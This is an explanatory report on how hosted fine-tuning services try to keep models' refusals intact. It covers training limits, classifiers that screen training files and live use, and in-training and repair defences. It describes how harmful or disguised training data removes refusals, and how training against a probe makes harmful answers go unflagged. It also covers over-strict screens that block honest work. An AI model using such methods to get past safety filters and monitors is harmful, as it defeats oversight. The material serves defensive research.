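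### What the limits cost honest customers

Limits on epochs should affect few customers who have plenty of data. Google Skills, Google's training site, suggests two to four epochs for classification, summarisation, question answering and chat when a customer has at least 500 or 1,000 examples. Nova allows up to five.

Limits on epochs and learning rate would hurt customers with small datasets more than others. AWS says that smaller datasets generally need more epochs, and a sample job in OpenAI's documentation used ten. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends adding one or two epochs when a model does not follow its training data closely enough, which is most common in tasks with one correct answer, such as sorting messages into categories. If training does not seem to be settling on a solution, OpenAI recommends a higher learning rate. Strict limits on both would leave a small business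 with an undertrained model that it could improve only by collecting more data.

*Antibody* gives a direct example of this conflict. With the harmful share of the data held at 20%, ordinary fine-tuning on more examples made models better at mathematics but less safe. Stopping earlier or using less data would have reduced both effects.

A limit on total training is better suited to stopping customers from teaching a model dangerous skills than to keeping its refusals intact, but it would also block honest customers with large datasets. A provider could instead have an employee review jobs above a certain size, since a customer with that much data can probably explain what it is for.

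## Classifiers that screen training data and live use

Limits on rank, epochs and learning rate apply equally to every job, whatever its training file contains. To treat a file of contracts differently from a file of bomb-making instructions, a provider has to assess the content. Providers usually do this with a classifier, a model that scores how likely each text is to break a rule. They can run classifiers on the training file before a job starts, and on prompts and answers once the tuned model is in use. The published evidence is stronger for screening live use, where mistakes also do less harm to honest customers.

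### From a score to a block

A classifier first converts a text into a list of numbers, x. The simplest kind then computes

score = σ(w·x + b)

where w·x multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a total of −4 gives 0.02. The developer supplies examples labelled harmful or harmless, and training adjusts w and b until the two groups get different scores. Larger classifiers, many of them language models, replace the weighted sum with many layers of computation but still produce a score.

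The labelled examples can be generated instead of collected from real users. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content and generated training examples from them. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate more examples.

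The provider then chooses a threshold and blocks any text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set thresholds for Anthropic's newer classifiers by running them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and choosing the point at which a classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations.

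Microsoft's live filters sort text into safe, low, medium and high severity. By default, they block medium and high, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. For violence, the medium level includes both instructions for hurting someone and historical references to genocide that do not endorse it. The default setting could therefore block legitimate answers from a museum's chatbot, even if the classifier followed Microsoft's definitions perfectly.

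### How providers screen training files

None of the four categories in Microsoft's check on training files is about fraud or malware. Insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, would not normally fall into any of them either. Microsoft runs the checks in a private workspace and does not store the training data for them. This protects confidential files but leaves the company with less to study if a harmful job gets through.

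Screening training data only for the most dangerous topics would not be enough to preserve refusals. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed the models' refusals. The tuned models would then help with bombs and malware, though Stanford HAI notes that the researchers had not trained them on those tasks.

When OpenAI rejects a fine-tuning file, its message gives two possible reasons: the file contains too many examples that break the company's policies, or it is meant to make the model produce answers that break them. The first reason implies that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples, though the message gives no number. The second suggests that the company may also assess what the file as a whole would teach the model.

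According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the company drops training images that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) and can train on the rest. The rule is blunt, since most pictures of people are harmless. A clothing shop would lose every photograph of someone wearing its clothes, but it could still tune its chatbot on the others.

### Why a few flagged samples cannot sink a file

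A very accurate classifier can still reject most honest files if a single flagged sample is enough. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless samples, and its errors are independent. For a harmless file of 1,000 samples,

P(at least one flag) = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

so the provider would reject 63% of such files. For a file of 50 samples, the figure is about 5%. In practice, errors tend to cluster. A file about returned shoes may have none, while a crime writer's file may have dozens. Fewer files would then fail, but the same kinds of customers would fail repeatedly.

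A provider can avoid most of these rejections by rejecting a file only when the classifier flags at least five samples. About 0.4% of harmless 1,000-sample files would then fail. But a weak classifier would then miss most malicious files too. In 2023 tests by Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 21 of 100 harmful answers. If a malicious file contained ten examples like these, a rule that rejects any file with a flag would catch it about 91% of the time, and the five-flag rule about 4%. With a classifier that flagged 90% of harmful examples, the five-flag rule would catch more than 99.9% of these files.

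Like the automated auditor described earlier, a screen can also flag mostly honest jobs simply because malicious ones are rare. Let p be the share of jobs that are malicious, c the share of those that the screen catches, and f the share of honest jobs that it flags. Then

share of flagged jobs that are malicious = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

If 1 fine-tuning job in 1,000 is malicious, and the screen flags 95% of malicious jobs and 1% of honest ones, about 9% of the flagged jobs will be malicious.

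Catching every malicious job would hardly change the percentage of flagged jobs that are malicious. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A provider that wants to act on flags without mostly punishing honest customers should therefore reduce false positives first.

### Developers' complaints

Developers' posts on company forums describe how these errors can look to customers. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer ran every line of a training file through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged almost nothing, but OpenAI still rejected the file. The customer asked whether the company used a stricter check for fine-tuning or a hidden limit on total risk across all samples. *Fine-tuning blocked* reports that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but rejected the same data for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

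The screen can also be stricter than the model's own refusals. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a developer building a therapy assistant entered the training prompts into ChatGPT one by one and got good answers. OpenAI rejected the same material as training data, and the developer found no way to appeal. Therapy involves discussion of self-harm and abuse, so a training file for it may well contain many examples that look dangerous individually.

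Microsoft's customers have had similar trouble. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes a GPT-4o fine-tuning job that failed Microsoft's check for violence. The training data included dialogue from films and television. Cohen removed every conversation that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, but the job failed again, and Microsoft's interface did not show which rows caused the failure.

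Outsiders cannot inspect the files in these cases either, and they cannot tell from the posts how often legitimate jobs fail, because customers whose files pass have little reason to post. Cohen's problem may simply be that OpenAI's tool and Microsoft's screen are different classifiers and can give different results. The OpenAI cases could be due to different thresholds, or to a rule about the whole file that a line-by-line check would not reproduce.

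Identifying the flagged rows would help honest customers fix their files, but it would also show malicious customers what to change. As a compromise, a provider could give the details only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Providers could also count failed attempts, which would be especially useful at Microsoft because it doesn't charge for jobs that fail the data check.

### When every sample looks harmless

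The main weakness of screening samples one at a time is that the effect of training depends on the whole file. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, showed on OpenAI's service that such screening can fail when every sample looks harmless.

Screening also misses accidental damage from clean data. Cao and colleagues found weakened refusals in 84 of their 138 tuned models, all trained on ordinary public datasets. A provider therefore needs safeguards that do not depend on finding a bad sample. It can examine the whole job and the tuned model, as auditing agents do, or change how the model learns from the file.

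An, Yang and colleagues found in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (June 2026) that two published safety classifiers, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, flagged samples with hidden harmful material much less often than openly harmful ones. Their defence works on individual tokens during training, so it can reduce what the model learns from one part of an example and keep the rest.

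The method needs two fixed copies of the model. One is the original, with its safety training intact. The other is an unsafe copy, which the researchers made by training the original on 2,500 harmful examples. For each token in a customer's training answer, the service compares the probabilities that the two copies give it. If they are similar, the token is probably harmless. If the unsafe copy gives it a much higher probability, the token probably belongs to a harmful answer. With the paper's settings, the weight that training gives each token is roughly

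weight = min(1, 2p / (p + q))

where p is the original model's probability for the token and q is the unsafe copy's. Equal probabilities give a weight of 1, which is ordinary training. If q is nine times as high as p, the weight is 0.2, and if it is 99 times as high, the weight is 0.02.

The researchers tested the defence on three open-weight models. They hid harmful material from two datasets, HEx-PHI and BeaverTails, in mathematics problems or dialogue summaries. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the defence.

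| Model | Mathematics with HEx-PHI | Mathematics with BeaverTails | Summaries with HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.2 → 1.3 | 37.7 → 2.9 | 77.2 → 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.2 → 33.3 | 54.5 → 26.5 | 83.3 → 40.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5 → 42.0 | 59.7 → 19.0 | 90.0 → 75.4 |

The defence nearly eliminated the damage in two cases, both with Llama-2. In most of the others, the tuned model still answered at least a quarter of the harmful requests. That would probably be enough for a deliberate attacker, who can reword a refused request and try again.

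The defence worked better on openly harmful files, where it cut the rate from 62–95% to 2–17%. It also reduced accidental damage. After training on ordinary dialogue summaries, the three models answered 20–25% of harmful requests without the defence, and 2.1%, 13.6% and 14.2% with it.

When hidden material appeared in only 1% of the samples in the file, An and colleagues measured a harmful-response rate of 31.8% in Qwen after ordinary fine-tuning and 16.3% with the defence. This result matters for providers that tolerate a small percentage of bad samples, since even a few can do damage.

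The method seems to affect honest customers' results only modestly. Across the nine combinations in the table, the change in score on the customer's task ranged from a 4.1-point drop to a 1.1-point gain. For Qwen, training the unsafe copy took 62 seconds on four of Nvidia's high-end H200 processors, and calculating the probabilities for about 8,000 samples took another 52 seconds. A provider could reuse the unsafe copy for every job on the same base model, but it would have to score each new file and keep the unsafe copy secure.

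The defence depends on the harmful examples used to make the unsafe copy. When 250 examples were used instead of 2,500, Llama-2's harmful-response rate in one test rose from 14.3% to 19.8%. If a customer's file contains a kind of harm that the examples don't cover, the two copies may give a token similar probabilities, and the token then keeps its full weight. The same should happen with much of the technical material that could teach a model a dangerous skill, because the copies differ mainly in how readily they answer harmful requests, not in their technical knowledge. The method is therefore much better suited to preserving refusals than to preventing a model from learning dangerous skills.

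### Filters that fine-tuning does not change

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the company's live filters as classification models that run alongside the main model. If the filter blocks a prompt, the customer's program receives an error. If the service sends an answer as the model writes it, the filter stops the answer when it detects harmful content, so the user may already have read the beginning.

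For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI has a stricter option: it can withhold the whole answer while it runs more checks. If a customer's application gives each user an identifier, OpenAI can also block one user without cutting off the whole organisation. It may currently do this over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a chemistry student blocked by mistake could not regain access under the same one.

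Customers cannot train these filters away because a fine-tuning job updates only the model or its adapter, and the filter has its own parameters. If a customer removes every refusal from a model, the tuned model will write more harmful answers, but the provider still sends them through the same filter, with the same threshold, before they reach the user.

This protection has gaps unrelated to training. Microsoft lets customers configure its live filters, so a customer may be able to loosen a filter that training cannot change. If Microsoft's filter fails or takes too long, the service returns the answer unfiltered, with an error message noting this. A short outage matters little if the model still refuses harmful requests, but if fine-tuning has removed those refusals, the outage could leave the model with no protection. Blocking every answer during an outage would avoid this but interrupt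 honest customers' products.

### Filters that read the model's own activity

Some newer filters are only partly separate from the model. They use probes on its internal activity, which need very little extra computation because they reuse what the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

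Fine-tuning can change the activity that a probe measures, even though it leaves the probe's own weights unchanged. The effect depends greatly on where the probe reads that activity. In models with weakened refusals, Cao and colleagues' probes missed many harmful requests when they read the activity just before the answer began, but at most 3% when they read it at the end of the request. After only 25 of 200 training steps, the separation between harmful and harmless requests just before the answer had fallen to about half its original size. A provider using a probe of this kind should read the activity at the end of the request.

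These models had trained on benign data. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers instead trained a model directly against a fixed probe. The model's internal activity for harmful and benign answers shifted in the same direction, until the harmful answers fell on the safe side of the threshold and the probe stopped flagging them. In one run, the two groups were still easy to separate during the first few steps, so a newly fitted probe could have distinguished them. A customer of a hosted service would find it hard to train against the provider's probe without access to it. Even so, the provider should retest the probe on each tuned model.

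Retesting the classifier could also protect honest customers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes fitted to base models still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well in later versions of those models. However, a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set. A hospital or a security company would send many such prompts.

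### Measured results for live filters

Anthropic reports that in automated tests of its first constitutional classifiers, which filter live use, 86% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) succeeded against Claude alone. With the classifiers running, 4.4% succeeded, so they stopped about 19 of every 20 attacks that Claude's own refusals had failed to stop. This is encouraging for tuned models, because it suggests that a filter can stop most attacks even when refusals fail. The classifiers also increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

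The newer system evaluates each answer together with its prompt, which helps it detect harm that neither text would reveal alone. A probe scores every exchange, and if the score is high enough, a separate classifier scores it too. The final decision then uses a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Because a flag from the probe leads only to a second check, the probe's threshold can be low without causing many refusals. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 5.5% of exchanges went to the second check, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

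Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs by paying people to attack them. The attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious flaws per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
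|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system needed by far the least compute, but its advantage in security is less certain. Attackers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the system in the row above, they would have found between one and two, so the difference could easily be chance. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. Anthropic reports an 87% improvement in refusal rate over the original system's 0.38%, but the improvement over the first row of the table is about a third.

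The false-positive rate is still very low. The 0.05% of all traffic that was refused may include some harmful queries. Even if all of it was harmless, a customer sending 10,000 ordinary queries would have about five refused. An error in screening a training file, however, can block that customer's whole fine-tuning job.

Anthropic measured all this on its own models, not on versions that customers had tuned, and only for a narrow group of extreme dangers. Fine-tuning could shift a model's activity and cause the first-stage probe to miss a harmful exchange, which the second classifier would then never receive. A provider could fit a new probe for each tuned model, or use the design with two separate classifiers, which costs about eight times as much but does not depend on the tuned model's activity. The second option might also suit scientific customers better, because Cunningham and colleagues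 found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

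## Safeguards built into the training run

A provider that accepts a customer's file can still influence what the model learns from it, because the provider runs the training. It can add its own examples, penalise changes to the model, rule out certain changes, or correct the adapter before anyone uses it. *Antibody* and the token weighting tested by An and colleagues are two such safeguards. Researchers have tried most of the others only on small open-weight models. These safeguards often prevent accidental damage well, but results are more mixed against customers who deliberately choose harmful data.

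### Mixing in safety examples

In the simplest method, the provider keeps a collection of harmful requests paired with refusals, shuffles some of them into the customer's examples and runs the usual training algorithm. A retailer's examples, for instance, might teach the model about returns, while the added ones keep training it to refuse harmful requests.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA, an early Meta model without safety training, on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the model's answers much less harmful. With 500, it scored 77.1% on the BoolQ benchmark, compared with 77.2% without any. With 2,000, however, it responded over-cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless test questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

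That experiment gave a model refusals it had never had, whereas a fine-tuning service has to preserve existing ones. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how to preserve them by tuning three models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, translation and medical questions. For every 100 task examples, they added one safety example from one of two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table gives the average harmful-response rate in percent.

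| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| Aegis, chosen at random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |
| BeaverTails, chosen at random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |

Accuracy on the customer's task generally changed by no more than about two percentage points. Llama 3, for instance, solved 66.5% of the grade-school mathematics problems when it trained on mathematics and selected Aegis examples, compared with 66.2% when it trained on mathematics alone.

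Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than no safety data at all. The researchers blame noisy examples in the dataset. Their own method selects examples that correct something the model currently gets wrong. It averages the model's internal activity over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers, and gives any answer a refusal score according to which average it resembles more. It then ranks each candidate by

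priority = refusal score of the dataset's safe answer − refusal score of the model's own answer

A request that the model already refuses gets a low priority, because training on it would teach the model little. The method also selects only from examples that contain refusals, which may account for part of the improvement on BeaverTails. Two simpler methods with the same restriction left Llama 3 at 27.9% and 31.1%, far better than adding random examples but still worse than adding none.

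These files were all harmless, and mixing does less when the customer's file contains harmful examples. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Bianchi and colleagues' mixing approach on files of 1,000 examples, up to 20% of them harmful. On average, it lowered Llama-2's harmful-response rate from 21.5% to 16.2%, and accuracy on the task stayed at about 83–84%.

Adding more refusal examples may make the model refuse the customer's legitimate requests. Including harmless prompts that resemble attacks, together with helpful answers, can reduce this problem. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding one such prompt for each harmful one cut an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals of plain harmless requests from 32–36% to 14–17%, but raised the success rate of one set of attacks from 2–3% to 5–8%. A provider that serves hospitals might accept that trade-off, especially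 if it also filters live use.

Examples added to prevent emergent misalignment do not have to be refusals. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mixed 5% ordinary helpful answers into the training data. They chose answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and removed refusals because these tended to make the tuned model incoherent. After training on bad legal advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to 25.3% of unrelated questions without the added data and 0.8% with it. It still gave bad legal advice almost as often with the added data as without it.

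### Penalising distance from the original model

A provider can also change the objective that training tries to minimise. The usual choice is

loss = task loss + λ × D(tuned model, original model)

The task loss measures how badly the model predicts the customer's answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned and original models' predictions, and λ sets how much D counts. At each step, the service runs the customer's examples through the model twice, with the adapter on and off, and compares the predictions. This needs very little extra memory because the original model is the tuned model without its adapter.

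When Kaczér and colleagues set λ to 0.1, the penalty reduced misalignment caused by training on bad legal advice from 25.3% to 2.2%. To test whether the penalty also blocks legitimate learning, they invented an arithmetic task in which symbols such as + and × swap meanings. On the three versions with swapped symbols, the model reached 30–38% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning but only 0–1% with the penalty. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, it did slightly better with the penalty (44.6%) than without it (41.6%). An honest customer with an unusual format or notation could therefore pay for training that achieves nothing, while most other customers might not notice the penalty.

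The penalty can also resist changes the customer wants, because it compares the models on the customer's own examples. Qi and colleagues' limit on changes to the first five tokens is more selective, since it protects the part of the answer where refusals begin. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared this limit with other defences. Tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries raised its harmful-response rate from 0% to 15.4%. With the five-token limit, the rate was 3.3%, and the task score was 98.5 instead of 99.4.

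Protecting the opening of an answer may still not be enough, because a model can begin a refusal and then comply. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a programming model after harmful fine-tuning. For 32 of their test requests, the model assigned a refusal at least a 90% probability at the start of its answer, but in 22 of those cases it went on to produce harmful content.

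The SafeHold defence combines a distance penalty with safety examples. The provider keeps eight harmful requests, each paired with a full refusal, and uses them to add two terms to the training loss at every step. The first is the distance penalty, which keeps the tuned model's predictions for the first token of its answer close to the original model's. It is calculated on the provider's requests instead of the customer's examples. The second term trains the model on the whole refusal, so that it learns to continue a refusal as well as begin one.

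Across three models put through harmful fine-tuning, SafeHold lowered the average harmful-response rate by 72 percentage points compared with no defense. The defended models also scored 10.2 points higher on HumanEval, a programming test, but the harmful training may have lowered the undefended models' scores, so this result does not show that customers would get better models. The defended models refused only 2.7% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Using both terms worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test.

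Reinforcement fine-tuning can use some of the same methods. Kaczér and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with a grader, which raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. Accuracy reached 87.7% with a distance penalty and 91.3% when 5% ordinary examples were mixed in. Another method adds a direction associated with "evil" behaviour to the model's activity during training so that the model learns to counteract it. This worked well in supervised jobs but left accuracy here at 66% or lower. Kaczér and colleagues measured only how well the model learned the task in these runs, so the results do not show whether the methods keep it safe under a customer's grader.

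### Keeping changes away from refusals

If refusals depend on a few directions in the model's activity, the provider can try to stop the adapter from changing those directions. SaLoRA, which Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, introduced, does this by placing a fixed matrix C after the adapter. The provider feeds about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the original model and records each layer's output. It finds the strongest directions in those outputs and makes them the columns of a matrix U. The adapter's contribution to the output then changes from BAx to

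CBAx, where C = I − UUᵀ

I is the matrix that leaves its input unchanged, and UUᵀ gives the part of the input that lies along the protected directions. Multiplying by C removes that part, so the adapter cannot add anything to the layer's output along a column of U, whatever the values of A and B after training.

This rules out the simplest way for an adapter to suppress refusals. Cancelling a direction u in a layer's output requires a rank-one change whose output is always a multiple of u. If u is among the protected directions, C reduces that change to zero. But the adapter can still make changes in other directions, and later layers can turn those into a different answer.

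A null-space method protects the input side of each layer. In GuardSpace, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, the provider records the inputs that reach each layer when the model reads harmful prompts. It then builds a matrix P that keeps only the directions those inputs do not use, and the adapter's contribution becomes

BAPx

Px is zero for every recorded input, so the adapter has no effect. If this holds in every layer, the tuned model processes those prompts exactly as the original did and assigns the same probabilities to the first word of its answer. The adapter also starts from the parts of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts, while the rest stay frozen.

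After training on grade-school mathematics with GuardSpace, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmful-response rate of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0%. With AsFT, a rival method, the figures were 14.4% and 26.0%. The guarantee covers only inputs like those the provider recorded. Covering more kinds of harmful request would use up more directions, possibly until none remained unused. The provider would then have to treat rarely used directions as free, which would make the protection approximate.

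AsFT discourages certain changes without forbidding them. It estimates what safety training did to the weights by subtracting an unaligned version of the model from the aligned one. A customer of a closed-weight service could not do this, but the provider has both versions. AsFT then minimises

loss = task loss + λ‖ΔW⊥‖²

where ΔW⊥ is the part of the adapter's change that does not lie along the alignment direction, and the bars measure its size. On the files with up to 20% harmful examples, this cut Llama-2's average harmful-response rate from 21.5% to 4.1%, while accuracy went from 83.3% to 83.8%. At 20% harmful examples, the rate fell from 46.8% to 6.0%.

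The explanation of why AsFT works is less convincing than its results. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful updates are almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, but so is nearly every other update in a space with billions of dimensions. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel, harmful updates scored 0.0006 and random ones 0.0085. The penalty may therefore work partly by keeping all changes small. Their test of moving the weights directly provides better evidence, because the model stayed safe much farther along the alignment direction than along a harmful one.

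Freezing whole layers is a cruder way to protect refusals, and it works poorly. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) identified the layers that seemed to matter for refusal in six models and froze them during training. After training on 100 harmful examples, the models refused at most 3% of harmful requests, compared with more than 90% before. Their answers were harmful less often than after unrestricted training, but on most of the models well over half were still harmful. Training had done the damage in the unfrozen layers. Freezing middle layers also failed to preserve refusals, although adapters on middle layers had been especially effective at adding them in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments.

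Freezing helped when little of the data was harmful. With 5% harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 74–92% of harmful requests and learned the ordinary task. When the share of harmful examples rose to 15%, it refused only 8–14% of harmful requests. The safeguard therefore suits a customer whose file contains a few harmful examples that nobody noticed, but someone who wants to remove the refusals can include more of them.

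### Restricting direction or restricting rank

A rank limit caps how many directions an adapter can change in each matrix, but not which ones. At rank 16, training can change any 16 of the 4,096 directions in a typical layer's output, including the few that control refusal. A direction limit blocks changes to specific directions that the provider selects. If the provider protects 32 directions, the customer's adapter can still change any of the other 4,064, up to the rank the service allows.

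Restricting the direction of updates looks far better for preserving refusals than restricting their rank. Yang and colleagues used rank 8 for every method, so the fall from 21.5% to 4.1% was not due to a smaller adapter. No experiment on rank alone shows a comparable gain in a language model, and in one of them the lowest rank gave the most misaligned answers. Honest customers also lose less when most directions remain available.

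A direction limit requires the provider to know which directions to protect, and a mistake leaves the model exposed. A rank limit does not require this knowledge, and it may also slow the learning of a large body of new technical material, which a direction limit is designed to allow. A service worried about both the loss of refusals and the learning of such material could use the two limits together, as long as it does not rely on the rank limit to preserve refusals.

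### Repairing the tuned model

The provider can also let the customer's job run normally and then repair the model. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes that a provider who finds weakened refusals may not know which examples caused them, how the model changed, or whether the customer will tune it again. Repair methods therefore try to restore refusals without tracing the cause.

CSULoRA, from Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, works on the finished adapter and needs no further training. Like AsFT, it starts from the difference between a safety-trained model and its base version. From that difference it finds the main input and output directions that safety training changed in each matrix. It splits the adapter's change into four blocks, according to whether the input side, the output side, both or neither lie within those directions. The block that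 matches on both sides stays as it is. The method multiplies each of the others by

γ = 1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

where E is the block's energy (the sum of its squared entries) and E_ref is the energy of the matching block plus 5% of the total. Suppose the matching block has 40% of the energy and another has 45%. E_ref is then 45%, and γ is 0.5, so the method halves the second block. A block with 5% of the energy keeps 90% of its size. Finally, the method compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

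The researchers fine-tuned two models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. They compared CSULoRA with several alternatives, including Safe LoRA, an earlier repair that discards parts of the fine-tuning change instead of shrinking them. The table gives the harmful-response rate and the instruction-task score, both in percent.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, harmful | Llama-3.2-3B, task | Gemma-3-4B, harmful | Gemma-3-4B, task |
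|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

CSULoRA restored refusals in both Llama and Gemma. It kept about 60% of the customer's gains from tuning on Llama and all of them on Gemma. The harmful-response rate here counts any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as harmful, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the answers were.

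The other rows show the risk of choosing a defence based on one paper's results. Safe LoRA nearly eliminated the damage in Gemma but did nothing for Llama. SaLoRA helped somewhat with Llama and made Gemma slightly worse. However, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used 64 safety samples for SaLoRA, while its inventors used about 300. A provider would have to test a method on each model it offers, and probably retune the method's settings.

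One-example patching is simpler still. After the customer's job, Zhang, He and colleagues trained the model for ten more epochs on a single harmful request paired with a refusal, which an algorithm had selected from 256 candidates. For a Llama-2 model fine-tuned to write database queries, the patch took about a minute of processor time, cut the harmful-response rate from 15.4% to 0% and left the task score at 99.4. In models trained on 100 harmful examples, it cut the harmful-response rate from 95.5% to 0% for Llama 3 8B and from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral 7B, below Mistral's original 23.6%.

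The researchers explain this by comparing the gradients from different examples. The changes that restore refusals lie mostly in a few directions, nearly opposite to the changes that harmful examples produce. If this explanation is right, refusals are easy to restore for the same reason they are easy to remove, and another small fine-tuning job on harmful examples could undo the repair. The provider would therefore have to repeat the repair after every job, and on each saved checkpoint the customer can use.

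The same study also tested a closed-weight model, GPT-4.1. The researchers tuned it on the database task through OpenAI's service, which raised its harmful-response rate from 0% to 12.4%. They then ran a second job with ten safety examples, the minimum OpenAI accepts. The rate returned to 0%, and the task score went from 100.0 to 99.8. Scores on general tests also barely changed, but those tests might not reveal new refusals of legitimate medical or security questions. Because the training data was harmless, the result is evidence that the patch can repair accidental damage in GPT-4.1, but it does not show that the patch would work against deliberate removal of that model's safety training.

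Lee and colleagues developed and tested a repair that restored refusals in four models after short fine-tuning runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary differences in how the training ran weakened it, and an attacker who knew about the repair defeated it. A detector that looked for unusual changes to the weights missed most of the failures.

### Defences for open-weight models

A related group of defences is designed to make refusals survive even after the developer publishes the weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested two prominent examples, TAR and SEAM, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026). The protected models' harmful-response rates were mostly below 10% without an attack, but simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning raised them to between 16% and 96%. Both defences also lowered the MMLU score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model,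 from 68.0% to 63.0% with SEAM and to 47.4% with TAR.

The result does not transfer directly to a hosted service. The attacks depend on control over the model's weights or over how it generates an answer, and a customer who uploads a file and sends requests normally has much less control over either. Kuo and colleagues note that people with open weights can combine attacks and search for the best one in ways that hosted access does not allow. The customer also cannot delete a penalty from the provider's training code or skip the repair at the end. Even if the model fails to refuse, the provider's live filters still apply.

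TAR and SEAM left much of the harmful knowledge in the model, so anyone who got past the refusals could reach it. The four approaches described here share this weakness because they protect the model's refusals without removing its knowledge. A hosted customer can look for ways past the refusals by rewording requests, as FAR AI's researchers did with tuned versions of GPT-4.

Another part of the study is more relevant to hosted services because it used harmful fine-tuning, which a hosted customer can attempt. On the same Llama model, harmful fine-tuning produced a rate of 76.6% without a defence and 50.4% with TAR, the best of five defences built in beforehand. Stronger safety training before release is therefore unlikely to replace safeguards during the customer's job. The five defences did not include any of the in-training or repair methods above, so the 50.4% figure does not indicate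 how well those methods would perform.

Customers also control the training data, so they can run one job, test the result and adjust the next file, even if they never learn which safeguard the provider uses. Keeping the safeguard secret would slow them down but not stop them. Limiting repeated attempts and testing each safeguard against a customer who knows how it works would help more.

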